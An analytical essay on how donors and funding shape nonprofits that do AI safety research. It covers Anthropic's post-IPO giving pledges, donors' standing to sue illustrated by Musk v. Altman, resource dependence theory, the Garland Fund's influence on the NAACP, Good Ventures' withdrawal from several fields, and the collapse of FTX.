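| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable announced | The company owns the fund and rules out using its shares for lobbying or political giving |
| Employees' pledges | $21 billion | Most shares locked for up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027 | Employees pledge shares, and some use DAFs |
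| Company match | $49 billion | No date announced | One or three shares for each share pledged |
| Co-founders' pledges | $118 billion | Locked for up to 365 days, until November 2027, with some shares eligible around May | Not legally binding |

The employees' lock-up could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter 2027 results, and the founders' could end after the third-quarter results. A research organization that counted on a large gift in January would probably be disappointed.

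The founders' pledge is the largest commitment and the weakest. In its filing for the stock market listing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled amounts, recipients or timing. The pledge's value also depends on Anthropic's share price. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price in October, and the listing price a few weeks later raised that estimate by about 40%. In its first three days of trading, the stock opened at $111.50 and closed as low as $87.64. As with MIRI's tokens, such falls don't affect an employee's gift once the sponsor has sold the shares.

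The Public Benefit Fund works quite differently from a DAF. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, which chose this form so it could move between different kinds of giving. Anthropic's board may add 2% of the company's shares to the initial 5% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. If the baseline is the $83 listing price, the next step comes at about $124.50 a share. Anthropic says it might make large gifts to nonprofits or pay money directly to particular groups of people. A DAF couldn't make those direct payments without tax. Because the fund isn't an adviser to somebody else's charity, it can also sign grant agreements with milestones and consent clauses.

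It is unclear who will decide on those grants. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted in October that Anthropic had named neither the fund's overseers nor its recipients, and the company has since promised more detail in the coming months. By comparison, Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) points out that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI and can appoint its board. An AI safety group can't yet tell whether Anthropic's fund would give it general support, or whether the ban on lobbying would apply to a grantee that spends a little of its general support on legislation. It might also hesitate to take the money if its work includes criticizing Anthropic.

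In November Anthropic itself pledged $50 million to a DAF at the San Francisco Foundation, the grantmaker that had earlier failed to loosen the terms of the Buck trust. The money is for Bay Area nonprofits through 2027, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a shelter and other local charities. Anthropic chose that schedule, which shows that a DAF can spend quickly when its donor wants it to.

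People disagree about whether the staff will do the same. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, told Pollard that people working in AI are already giving. The historian Benjamin Soskis thinks AI donors may feel unusual urgency, but says few technology executives have managed to give most of their money away. Nash sells accounts to these donors, so Soskis's doubts deserve more weight until the lock-ups end.

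### Donors without staff

A foundation's program officer might spend weeks on a request to change a grant, asking for a new budget and taking the request to a committee. The engineer can read the laboratory's two-page memo and email the sponsor the same night. For an organization with four months of runway, that speed may matter more than the terms of the grant letter.

But the engineer may also approve a bad plan. A program officer who funds 20 safety groups might know that three of them are already writing the same policy papers, or that the laboratory's disappointing result came from a badly designed experiment. The engineer probably knows neither unless she works in the field. Some Anthropic staff do work in it, and could question an interpretability team more closely than most foundations could, but they may be no better than other donors at judging a plan to lobby state legislatures.

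A donor who agrees to everything at once in effect gives the grantee the same free hand as in the earlier worked example. She therefore loses little if the organization is reliable, but a lot if it isn't.

It would be worse for her to insist on approving changes she can't judge. In the same example, if she answered at random and each request still caused the usual delay, a grantee that was wrong a fifth of the time would produce 7.60. That is no better than if she forbade any change, and less than the 8.64 it would produce if it could change strategy freely. Unless she has expert help, she should check the organization when she chooses it and then leave the purpose as general support.

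She can get that help without hiring anyone. Section 4966 allows for accounts where the donor has designated another person to advise, so she could give the role to a grantmaker she trusts. The DAF couldn't pay that person for the advice, because the tax code treats such payments as improper benefits, so she would have to pay them herself or choose an adviser with other funding. She could also recommend a grant to a regranting fund and let its staff choose. Either way, the laboratory would again deal with someone who could ask hard questions, and would probably wait longer for an answer.

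Donors can usually ask the sponsor to withhold their names, which leaves the laboratory unable to talk to them even informally. If the grant is for general support, this suits a laboratory that is changing direction, because the donor can't lobby or threaten its leaders. If the grant is restricted, the laboratory can only write to the sponsor to request a change and hope that the sponsor passes the request on. The laboratory also can't find out whether the donor would support the new plan, so it should budget as if an anonymous gift won't be repeated.

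## Can a donor go to court to stop a change of direction?

A donor who objects to the laboratory's turn to policy can refuse to release a restriction or stop giving, but usually can't sue. Under the traditional rule in the United States, only a state's attorney general can enforce the purpose of a charitable gift. The donor has given the money away, and the gift exists to benefit the public, whom the attorney general represents. The rule also protects charities from lawsuits by past supporters who dislike a new program.

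A recipient's broken promise can go unenforced if the donor didn't reserve the right to sue. In the 1980s the Carl J. Herzog Foundation agreed to give the University of Bridgeport up to $250,000 for scholarships, which the university awarded to nursing students. The university closed its nursing school in 1991, and the foundation alleged that the money had gone into general funds. Connecticut's highest court held in 1997 that the foundation couldn't bring the case because it hadn't reserved a right to enforce its terms. The attorney general could have sued, but attorneys general have few lawyers for charity cases, and $250,000 is a small matter to them.

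Philanthropy Roundtable has introduced a model bill in several states that would let donors sue. Most states have also adopted the Uniform Trust Code, which lets the person who creates a charitable trust sue to enforce it. But most research groups are nonprofit corporations that receive grants under short letters, and a judge may decide that such a letter didn't create a trust.

### California's exceptions

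California has gone further than most states. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), a minority of trustees sued to stop their osteopathic college from becoming a conventional medical school, and the state's Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. It reasoned that trustees are few and have a duty to look after the charity, so letting them sue wouldn't expose it to harassment from the general public. Justice Roger Traynor remarked in passing that donors who direct their gifts to a particular use also have an interest in how the charity spends them.

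In *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a donor had endowed a chair in cardiothoracic surgery to support basic science research. If UCLA didn't meet the conditions, the chair would go to another University of California medical school. The donor complained that UCLA had never hired a qualified person, and UCLA replied that only the attorney general could sue. An appeals court ruled that the donor could sue. It treated the gift mainly as a contract with conditions, but added that the donor could have sued even if the gift had been a charitable trust.

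The American Law Institute's Restatements of Trusts have also moved toward letting donors sue. The 1959 edition expressly denied the settlor, the person who creates a trust, any right to enforce a charitable one. Section 94 of the third edition, from 2012, includes the settlor among those who may sue. A Restatement isn't a statute, so each state's courts decide how much of it to follow.

### Musk's gifts to OpenAI

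*Musk v. Altman* tested these exceptions with far more at stake. Before the trial, the judge set out the undisputed facts in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2026). Musk founded OpenAI in December 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. Its founding certificate committed it to seek to open source its technology "when applicable", and ruled out private gain. Musk gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. The first payments went through YC.org, a charity that received money for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. Later payments went through his donor advised funds. The two sides never signed a gift agreement.

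By 2017 OpenAI's founders doubted that donations could pay for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can), and they discussed adding a for-profit company. On September 20 of that year, Musk told the others by email to leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and he refused to send more money until they firmly committed to staying. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman told Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, that he would like to continue with it.

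But in November Brockman wrote in his private notes that he couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (By b-corp he meant a for-profit company with a social purpose.) He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him.

Musk left the board in February 2018, shortly after suggesting that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, his car company, "as its cash cow". He agreed to keep donating and paid just under $10 million more toward the rent. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP. It capped investors' returns, but at more than $250 billion, and the nonprofit would share in the remaining profit only after investors reached that cap. The nonprofit then moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property into the new company. Microsoft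 invested $1 billion that July and more than $12 billion later.

Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024, after dropping an earlier suit in state court. In October 2025, while the case was pending, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, and Microsoft received 27%.

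### Why the judge let the case go to trial

OpenAI argued that Musk lacked standing because California had never adopted the newer Restatement's rule on settlors. Gonzalez Rogers answered that California courts regularly rely on the newer Restatement, and that OpenAI had cited no case requiring them to adopt it phrase by phrase. She also found that Musk had a special interest because he had kept a right to advise on the money and had some evidence that he had attached conditions to it.

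Federal courts also require a plaintiff to have suffered a personal injury. OpenAI argued that Musk had none, because he had given up ownership and control when he paid the intermediaries. It relied on *Pinkert*, in which the Ninth Circuit had turned away a donor who complained about the fees on his donor advised fund. The judge thought OpenAI was stretching that decision, for these reasons:

- Musk was suing the charity that received the gift for breaking its alleged terms, while Pinkert had sued the sponsor over its charges.
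- Musk had actually used his right to advise, and the sponsors had sent the money where he recommended.
- The trial judge in *Pinkert* had distinguished donors who sue to enforce a restriction, because Pinkert's gift had none.

She added that a ruling for OpenAI would make a large share of charitable trusts harder to enforce. That is a good practical argument because so much money now moves through donor advised funds, but an appeals court could reject her conclusion. The fund sponsors, Fidelity and Vanguard, owned the money when it reached OpenAI, so a court might regard them as the donors and Musk as an adviser with no terms of his own to enforce. One trial judge's order also doesn't bind other courts, and a donor in Connecticut would be unwise to rely on it.

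OpenAI's remaining argument was that Musk had given for its general purposes and so had created no trust. The judge held that the two terms he alleged, openness and nonprofit status, could create a trust even though OpenAI was already an open-source nonprofit when he gave. The trial was to settle whether he had attached those terms to his donations.

The judge also kept Microsoft in the case, on the claim that it had helped OpenAI breach its duties. In 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans, and couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". OpenAI had assured Microsoft in their contracts that the deals broke no obligation to anyone else, but that wasn't enough to avoid a trial. A foundation that pays for the laboratory's new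 policy program faces a similar but much smaller risk. It should ask to see the terms of the laboratory's earlier grants, and shouldn't help spend money that it knows another donor restricted to interpretability.

### Did OpenAI promise to stay a nonprofit?

Musk's best evidence comes from the autumn of 2017. He told the founders in writing that his funding depended on their staying with the nonprofit. They reassured him, and he kept donating for three years. Brockman's notes suggest that Brockman knew the reassurance might turn out to be false. Scott's email shows that he, an outsider with long experience of the industry, also assumed that donors had paid for something open and noncommercial.

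OpenAI argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk sued because he couldn't control it, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers asked every witness to describe a specific restriction on Musk's gifts. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's report that none could, including Musk's financial adviser, Jared Birchall, and his chief of staff, Sam Teller. Musk's Tesla proposal is also hard to reconcile with a belief that OpenAI had to remain a charity. OpenAI had even better evidence on openness. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to the other founders that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup".

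OpenAI also defended the change on its merits. Sarah Eddy, one of its trial lawyers, told The American Lawyer (2026) that OpenAI couldn't have pursued its mission without for-profit partnerships and structures. Defense lawyers pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth roughly $200 billion (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Louis Dudney, a forensic accountant who traced Musk's donations, testified that OpenAI had used all of them for the nonprofit's mission (Local News Matters). If that is right, OpenAI changed its strategy but kept its mission. Musk answered that the nonprofit form was part of what he had paid for, so good results under another form couldn't satisfy him.

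The evidence supports only a narrow promise. Altman expressed enthusiasm but set no period for it. About three-quarters of Musk's money arrived before he left the board, and most of it before the emails of September 2017, so the reassurances can't have been a condition of those gifts. At most they covered the later payments, which OpenAI had spent on rent by 2020. That is weak grounds for undoing the structure of a company valued at $852 billion. Brockman's notes are better evidence of deceit than of a restriction, because someone can mislead a donor even when the gift has no terms.

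Musk could have based a stronger case on the founding documents, which predate all of his gifts and tie every donation to a nonprofit with a public purpose, whatever anyone wrote in 2017. But any donor to any charity could make the same argument, and the law generally leaves it to the attorney general to enforce a charity's founding purposes.

### The verdict on timing

On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so they didn't decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

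Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, counted from when he discovered the alleged wrong or should have. He filed in August 2024, so his trust claim against OpenAI was late if he had reason to know before August 2021, and his unjust enrichment claim was late if he had reason to know before August 2022. For Microsoft, which he added as a defendant later, the date was November 2021. The table lists what he learned and when, and only the last event came after those dates.

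| Date | What Musk learned | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | His co-founders favored a for-profit affiliate | Threatened to stop giving, and later testified that he had suspected he was "being swindled" |
| August 2018 | Altman sent him a term sheet for OpenAI LP | Didn't reply |
| March 2019 | Altman sent a draft announcement, and OpenAI published the news | Asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it |
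| September 2020 | Press reported Microsoft's exclusive license to GPT-3 | Wrote publicly that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion | Later gave 2023 as the year he discovered the wrong |

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and told him too little. This was a reasonable point about 2019, since Altman had assured him that investors "should never expect a profit", and there is no evidence that Altman mentioned the size of the cap or the transfer of assets. In January the judge had found the question open enough for a trial. Musk testified that his suspicion grew in three phases, the last starting around 2022, but The Ringer (2026) judged that this account failed to hold the jury's attention. His posts and emails from years earlier were simpler to follow.

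The jury's role was advisory, so the judge could have rejected its finding. She adopted it, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

Musk dismissed the result as a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that his lawyers were preparing it in late May. Appeals courts normally accept a trial judge's findings of fact, such as when Musk discovered the alleged wrong, unless they are clearly erroneous. Musk has a small opening because the jury was only advisory. In Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), the law professor Shari Diamond says that advisory verdicts technically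 have "no standing" with a higher court. The Ninth Circuit would therefore review the judge's own finding and owe the jurors' view no deference.

With the case dismissed, no court has decided whether a few emails can attach binding terms to a large gift, or whether a charity that moves its assets into a company betrays donors who gave to a nonprofit. Philanthropy Roundtable had also hoped to learn whether a founder can rely on an implied agreement with the other founders in place of an ordinary gift agreement. The ruling on donor advised funds stands for now, but OpenAI could challenge it again if the appeal revives the case.

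The court also didn't get to remedies, which it had reserved for a second phase. Musk wanted $150 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, Altman removed from the board and the for-profit structure undone. Even if he had proved a breach, a judge might have hesitated to unwind billions of dollars of other people's investments over $38 million in gifts. This would be less of a problem for a donor with a modest claim on a young organization, which is another reason to sue early.

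### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could ask whether the restructuring protected charitable assets, whoever had donated them. They didn't need to prove that anyone had made Musk a promise. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, declined to join Musk's lawsuit in April 2025, and both offices negotiated directly with OpenAI for nearly a year.

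OpenAI's plan in December 2024 was to give the for-profit company control of its own business and leave the nonprofit with shares. In May 2025, after discussions with both offices, it dropped that plan and kept the nonprofit in charge. In October Delaware's Kathleen Jennings announced that she didn't object to the revised restructuring, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The main terms were:

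- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns.
- The nonprofit's safety and security committee can require changes to a model or halt its release. Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's.
- OpenAI must notify Delaware's attorney general before significant changes to its governance.
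- OpenAI stays in California.

These terms cover the whole organization, and OpenAI accepted them without a trial. But the attorneys general were acting for the public, so they could approve a restructuring that a major donor wanted to stop. The terms do not require OpenAI to open source its models, which was one of the two conditions Musk said he had attached. In February 2026 the two sides were still arguing about how much the jury should hear about the approvals, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*.

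It is less clear how much the terms will restrain OpenAI. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, and they may be reluctant to overrule themselves. The old structure had already failed to restrain the company. According to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, when the nonprofit's board fired Altman in 2023, pressure from Microsoft and the employees brought him back within five days, and most of the directors left. The requirement to consider only the mission on safety questions is an improvement on paper, but it will matter only if some director is willing to lose money over it.

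California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so donors who have missed their own deadline to sue can still complain to that office. A complaint about the laboratory's $1.5 million grant is more likely to lead to an official letter asking for an account of the money than to a year of negotiation. The laboratory could answer that letter easily if it had kept the grant separate and obtained a written release.

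### What to write down, and when to tell donors

The term sheet that Altman sent Musk in August 2018, which Musk never answered, later helped OpenAI show that he had known enough to sue years before he did. A laboratory should likewise write to its donors before it changes direction, or at least as it does so.

The message has to be candid to have this effect. Suppose the laboratory tells its donors in March 2027 that it is closing its interpretability team and moving the staff to policy, and explains how it will spend its remaining grants. A California donor with a claim for breach of charitable trust would normally have until March 2030 to sue. If the laboratory sends only a newsletter about its growing interest in policy, and the donor learns the rest in 2029, the deadline could fall in 2032. By then the laboratory may have spent the money, and the people who remember the agreement may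 have left.

Early notice also lets donors object while they can still affect the decision. The laboratory might lose some gifts as a result, but it would lose most of them anyway when the donors found out.

The grant letter can prevent much of the argument about old emails with a sentence such as "This letter contains all the terms of the gift, and the laboratory may change its research methods, publication policy and legal form." A donor who can't accept that will usually object before paying. When a donor later writes, as Musk did, that further money depends on a commitment, the laboratory shouldn't answer with enthusiasm. It can accept the condition and record it, or it can reply that it expects to stay in technical research this year but can't promise more, though it may then lose the money.

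Donors who want to be able to enforce a purpose should also put that right in the gift agreement. Herzog's foundation lost because it hadn't reserved a right to sue, while L.B. Research had a written condition that would move its endowed chair to another school. Musk could have asked for a one-sentence condition requiring OpenAI to pay an equal sum to another charity if it moved its technology into a for-profit company. If the money comes through a donor advised fund, the donor should ask the sponsor to include the condition in its own grant letter, so that enforcing it doesn't depend on the January 2026 order surviving an appeal.

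## Can a funder steer an organization without any written restriction?

A donor who attached no terms to a gift to a laboratory has nothing to enforce in court, but can still decide not to give again. The laboratory's leaders know this when they make their plans. If one foundation supplies most of their general support, they will probably consider how it would react to a move into policy work before anyone at the foundation has heard of the idea.

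### Why unrestricted money still carries influence

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik developed resource dependence theory in the 1970s to explain how outsiders gain influence over organizations they don't own. Every organization needs things it can't produce itself, and whoever controls those things has some power over it. Money is one, and Newcastle University's *Resource Dependence Theory* also lists information, materials and legitimacy. Pfeffer and Salancik argued that dependence is greatest when an organization can't manage without a resource, the supplier is free to withhold it, and few others offer it.

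General support often lets a foundation steer a laboratory without written restrictions, because the foundation has no obligation to renew the grant. Suppose a laboratory spends $1.8 million a year, of which one foundation gives $1.2 million. The leaders put the chance of renewal at 90% if they stay with interpretability and 60% if they turn to policy. They can then expect a budget of $1.68 million for interpretability or $1.32 million for policy, so policy work would have to do about 27% more good per dollar to match the expected good from interpretability. If the foundation gave only $600,000, and the other donors were happy with either plan, the figure would be about 12%.

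The 60% is a guess, and the foundation may never learn that it affected the decision. If the foundation would have welcomed the policy work, the laboratory has given up a better plan unnecessarily.

The theory is easy to apply too widely, because almost any decision that pleases a funder can look like dependence. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, cite Pfeffer's own complaint that it had become little more than an appealing metaphor. To be useful here, it has to separate three effects that look alike from outside:

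- **Selection.** The funder picks organizations that already agree with it. No organization changes its plans, but a whole field can change, because groups that disagree stay small or never start.
- **Anticipation.** A grantee guesses what the funder wants and adjusts. This leaves few records, since nobody writes a memo about the proposal they decided not to send.
- **Open pressure.** The funder's staff tell the grantee what they want, in letters or meetings that a historian might later find.

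When a donor's priorities change, some nonprofits leave, some bargain, some comply, and some adapt because they come to see good reason to. AbouAssi and Tschirhart, in *Testing the Strategic Response Model to Show Joint Effect of Resource Dependency*, studied how 49 Lebanese environmental groups responded to the demands of foreign government donors. Their model predicts a group's response from the combination of its dependence on the donor and its position in the wider network of donors, so the donor's share of the budget is only part of the explanation.

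### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

The best-documented dispute about a funder's influence on strategy involves the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund, and one of its grantees, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). Charles Garland, an heir who thought his inheritance unjust, gave about $1 million to the new foundation in 1922. It supported labor organizing, radical publishing and the rights of minorities. The NAACP, the leading US civil rights organization, was then working mainly to end lynching and mob violence. In the 1930s it turned to the lawsuits against segregated schools that led to the Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954.

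Francis (2019) argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* that the Garland Fund caused much of this change through what she calls movement capture. She read the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and counted how often they mentioned violence, education, labor and voting. Violence was mentioned most often in every year until 1931, after which mentions of education rose sharply. Before the Garland Fund, no foundation had supported the NAACP, and no donor had given it as much as $1,000.

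Garland had told the Fund's directors not to use conditions or promises to control the groups they supported, and at first they only responded to applications. In May 1929, with the money running down, they stopped taking applications and began sponsoring their own projects. A committee that included the lawyer Morris Ernst and James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and was the Fund's only Black director, then proposed a legal campaign costing about $300,000. The smallest item in its budget was $10,000 for work against lynching. Five years earlier, in a report for the Fund, Johnson had listed the campaign against lynching as the first priority and school funding as the last.

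In March 1930 Ernst complained that the NAACP's Walter White was slow to send figures for a cheaper version. Johnson privately advised White to find out what Ernst had in mind, and White wrote to Ernst that if he explained, "I will give you what you want." White sent a draft that followed Ernst's suggestions and added that he had no pride of authorship. The Fund's directors voted six to five to approve $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railroad cars, juries and housing. The Fund held three of the five seats on the joint committee that oversaw the money.

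The grant named a purpose, so it was restricted. But Francis's evidence mostly concerns the months before the grant, when the Fund had no legal hold over the NAACP's plans. White's letters show that he anticipated the Fund's wishes and also faced some open pressure.

John Fabian Witt, a legal historian at Yale, reads the same history differently in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (2022). He points out that the Fund's first grant to the NAACP paid for newspaper advertisements against lynching, and that the school campaign eventually took only 3% of the Fund's money. The stock market crash cut the promised $100,000 to barely $30,000. He also traces the interest in schools to the NAACP itself. W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited its magazine, had asked the Fund to pay for a study of unequal school spending in the South. Johnson and White argued that better schools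 would help Black workers organize, which appealed to directors who had watched a decade of strikes fail.

The 3% figure is weak evidence against capture because it measures how much the campaign mattered to the Fund, whereas Francis's argument depends on how much the money mattered to the NAACP. The NAACP also planned the campaign while it still expected $100,000 from the Fund. Witt's stronger point is that Johnson held positions at both organizations. The directors who opposed the grant included Roger Baldwin, who ran the Fund, and the Communists on its board, so the Fund hardly had a settled preference for the school campaign.

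Francis calls it incomplete to explain the NAACP's change of agenda as a survival strategy, because that ignores how little freedom Black leaders had when white donors controlled nearly all the money. Her argument is persuasive about their bargaining position, but it doesn't show which cause they would have chosen with their own money. White's letters are ambiguous too, since part of his quarrel with Ernst was about cost estimates.

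Other scholars have moved toward Witt's view. Adams (2025), in *The Radical Fund Behind Brown*, thinks it is time to stop seeing the school cases as a middle-class project that replaced deeper change. Goluboff (2025), in *Putting labor, civil rights, and civil liberties at the center*, calls her earlier use of the Garland Fund "fleeting and piecemeal." She had treated the campaign's founding report, by the lawyer Nathan Margold, largely as a sign that the NAACP cared little about Black labor. Witt once argued that the NAACP had co-opted the Fund, but in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (Witt, 2025) he describes "mutual remaking" and concedes that the committees reviewing proposals had almost complete control over what the Fund paid for in their fields.

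Francis probably has the better account of why violence dropped out of the 1930 proposal. But the NAACP pursued the school cases for two decades after the Garland money had mostly gone, which is hard to explain if its leaders had only been humoring a donor. The funder's influence lasted much longer than its money, perhaps because the grant changed the leaders' minds or because it paid for a start that made the work easier to continue than to drop.

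### Good Ventures leaves several fields

In mid-2024 Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, announced that it would stop supporting a handful of sub-causes, which made up less than 5% of its yearly giving, and that by default it wouldn't expand into new causes in the near term. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, apologized to the affected grantees for the unpleasant surprise and for not anticipating it better. He also wrote that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk.

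Good Ventures didn't publish a list of the areas it was leaving, but people in those fields worked out that they included wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp and insects, and digital minds (whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally). Five percent of a very large funder's budget can be most of a small field's funding. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, had relied on this funding for much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals. The Navigation Fund agreed to support the nonprofit's insect work through 2026, but other projects had no secure replacement funding.

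Good Ventures' co-founder Dustin Moskovitz explained the decision in a long public exchange with people in the field. He objected when they reduced it to a fear of bad publicity. He wrote that each new area also took energy, attention, political influence and tolerance for stress, all of which he had less of than money. He wasn't convinced, for example, that money for insects did more good than money for chickens or pigs. He had long deferred to Open Philanthropy's recommendations, until it became too much.

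Moskovitz didn't think he could escape responsibility by letting someone else choose the grants. In 2019 Good Ventures funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Many people in the city blamed Moskovitz, though he hadn't voted for Boudin. He had once suggested endowing an independent regranting organization, and his staff told him that critics would hold him responsible for its grants too.

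The decision also restricted Open Philanthropy. Its staff had been interested in digital minds as a possible new area, but Good Ventures wasn't willing to fund it, so Berger asked other donors to get in touch. In his review the following March, Berger warned that it was increasingly wrong to think of Open Philanthropy as a single funder making decisions from the top. He wrote that the spread of its grants across causes reflected its leaders' unconstrained recommendations less than it once had. This matters to grantees because some people had treated its budget as an expert judgment of which problems were most important, when a drop in funding for a topic might mean only that one donor was uncomfortable with it.

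In October 2025 Good Ventures reversed part of the decision. It was again willing to fund work on digital minds, and would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term future, case by case. Berger's update didn't mention invertebrates or wild animals. He played down the change because Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors who could fund such projects. The reversal came more than a year after the original decision, and some researchers may have left the field in the meantime.

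### The dispute over a chilling effect

Oliver Habryka was the most persistent critic in that exchange. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which operates the discussion site LessWrong and has worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He made two complaints.

Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from bringing in other funders. He had built a program called Lightspeed Grants so that donors besides Jaan Tallinn could give money to causes such as AI safety. After six months of delay, he wrote, Open Philanthropy told him it would fund only LessWrong, without asking what the rest would cost. He had also felt discouraged over several years, mostly by conversations with its staff and people close to them. Another participant thought it natural for Open Philanthropy to leave the program to Tallinn, since paying for Tallinn's grantmaking wouldn't make the field more diverse. Habryka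 replied that he had asked for development and running costs, and that the program was meant to attract donors other than Tallinn.

His other complaint was that people would now be afraid to study certain topics. He thought Good Ventures was excluding certain methods, associations and conclusions, even in work on AI risk, which Moskovitz also cared about. His main example was digital minds. If researchers believe they could lose their funding for reaching one conclusion, they may avoid the question altogether.

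Moskovitz accepted much of this. He was sorry that Open Philanthropy might have dissuaded Habryka, and took much of the responsibility for the lost time. He trusted Habryka's reading of how people felt, and wrote that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions," though he hadn't intended one and would try to reduce it. He agreed that he had judged broadly, because he couldn't know every grantee and had disagreed with too many outcomes to extend trust by default. But he didn't accept that he owed anyone continued support. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community around LessWrong, even if funding it did good on balance, and he hoped it would find donors who believed in it.

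He also argued that his power came from the lack of other donors, not from formal control, and offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board. This is close to what Pfeffer and Salancik would predict. If nobody else will pay, a funder can leave the board and keep nearly as much influence.

Berger said that Open Philanthropy remained open to working in the abandoned areas if another donor wanted to pay, but an anonymous participant had heard that managers simply told staff to stop. Outsiders can't determine which account is right, and much of Habryka's evidence is also secondhand and comes from someone who had lost funding. Moskovitz's concession is better evidence because he had strong reason to deny the effect.

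The lack of a list of excluded topics probably made researchers more cautious. A researcher who didn't know, for example, that shrimp welfare was excluded but moral philosophy was not might avoid all unusual topics. Moskovitz chose to be "less legible" because every detail he gave invited another argument. That may have served his own interests, but other donors couldn't easily see what needed their money, and the grantees he still wanted to fund had to guess which topics he would support.

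Good Ventures had no obligation to keep supporting work it doubted, and a rule that funders may never leave would discourage many people from giving. But Good Ventures could have reduced the damage with a public list, a year's notice and a final grant large enough to support grantees while they looked for other donors. Promising these exit terms would cost a funder far less than promising to renew.

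### Two funders and the collapse of FTX

For most of 2022 the field appeared to have a second very large funder. The FTX Future Fund, funded mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened that February and had committed about $160 million by September. Moskovitz later recalled feeling that plurality was finally happening. A group that Open Philanthropy turned down could now apply to another large funder, and a strategy shift that one funder disliked might appeal to the other.

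In November FTX could not return its customers' money and filed for bankruptcy. The Future Fund's staff resigned together, warning that the fund probably couldn't honor many of its commitments. Grantees had relied on those commitments to hire people and sign leases.

Open Philanthropy offered to consider requests from grantees who had lost FTX funding, but within days it paused most new commitments in its AI, biosecurity and community-building programs. With much less money in the field, it had to reconsider which projects were good enough to fund. Its own resources had already fallen that year along with technology shares. The failure of one of the two big funders therefore made it harder to get money from the other, even for grantees FTX had never funded.

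Grantees could also lose money they had already received. Under US bankruptcy law, a failed company's estate can often recover gifts, even from recipients who did nothing wrong, if the company made them while insolvent in the two years before the bankruptcy. A supplier can defend a payment by showing that it provided goods of equal value, but a charity usually gave the company nothing in return.

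Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and several related projects, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX sources in 2022. The FTX estate sought about $5 million from Lightcone and its parent charity. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, decided to return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

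Suppose two donors each pay half of the laboratory's $150,000 monthly costs, and it has $900,000 in reserve. If one stops giving, the reserve covers the gap for a year. If that donor instead goes bankrupt after 18 months of support, the estate might claim back $1.35 million, which the laboratory couldn't pay even if it closed that day. Having a second funder halves the loss when one donor stops giving, but it can't protect the laboratory from such a claim.

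Several funders are still better than one, especially when their fortunes come from different industries and their advisers don't all know each other. But fortunes in different industries can fall together. In 2022, two funders' fortunes fell, one in cryptocurrency and the other in a social media company.

### Money from AI companies and their owners

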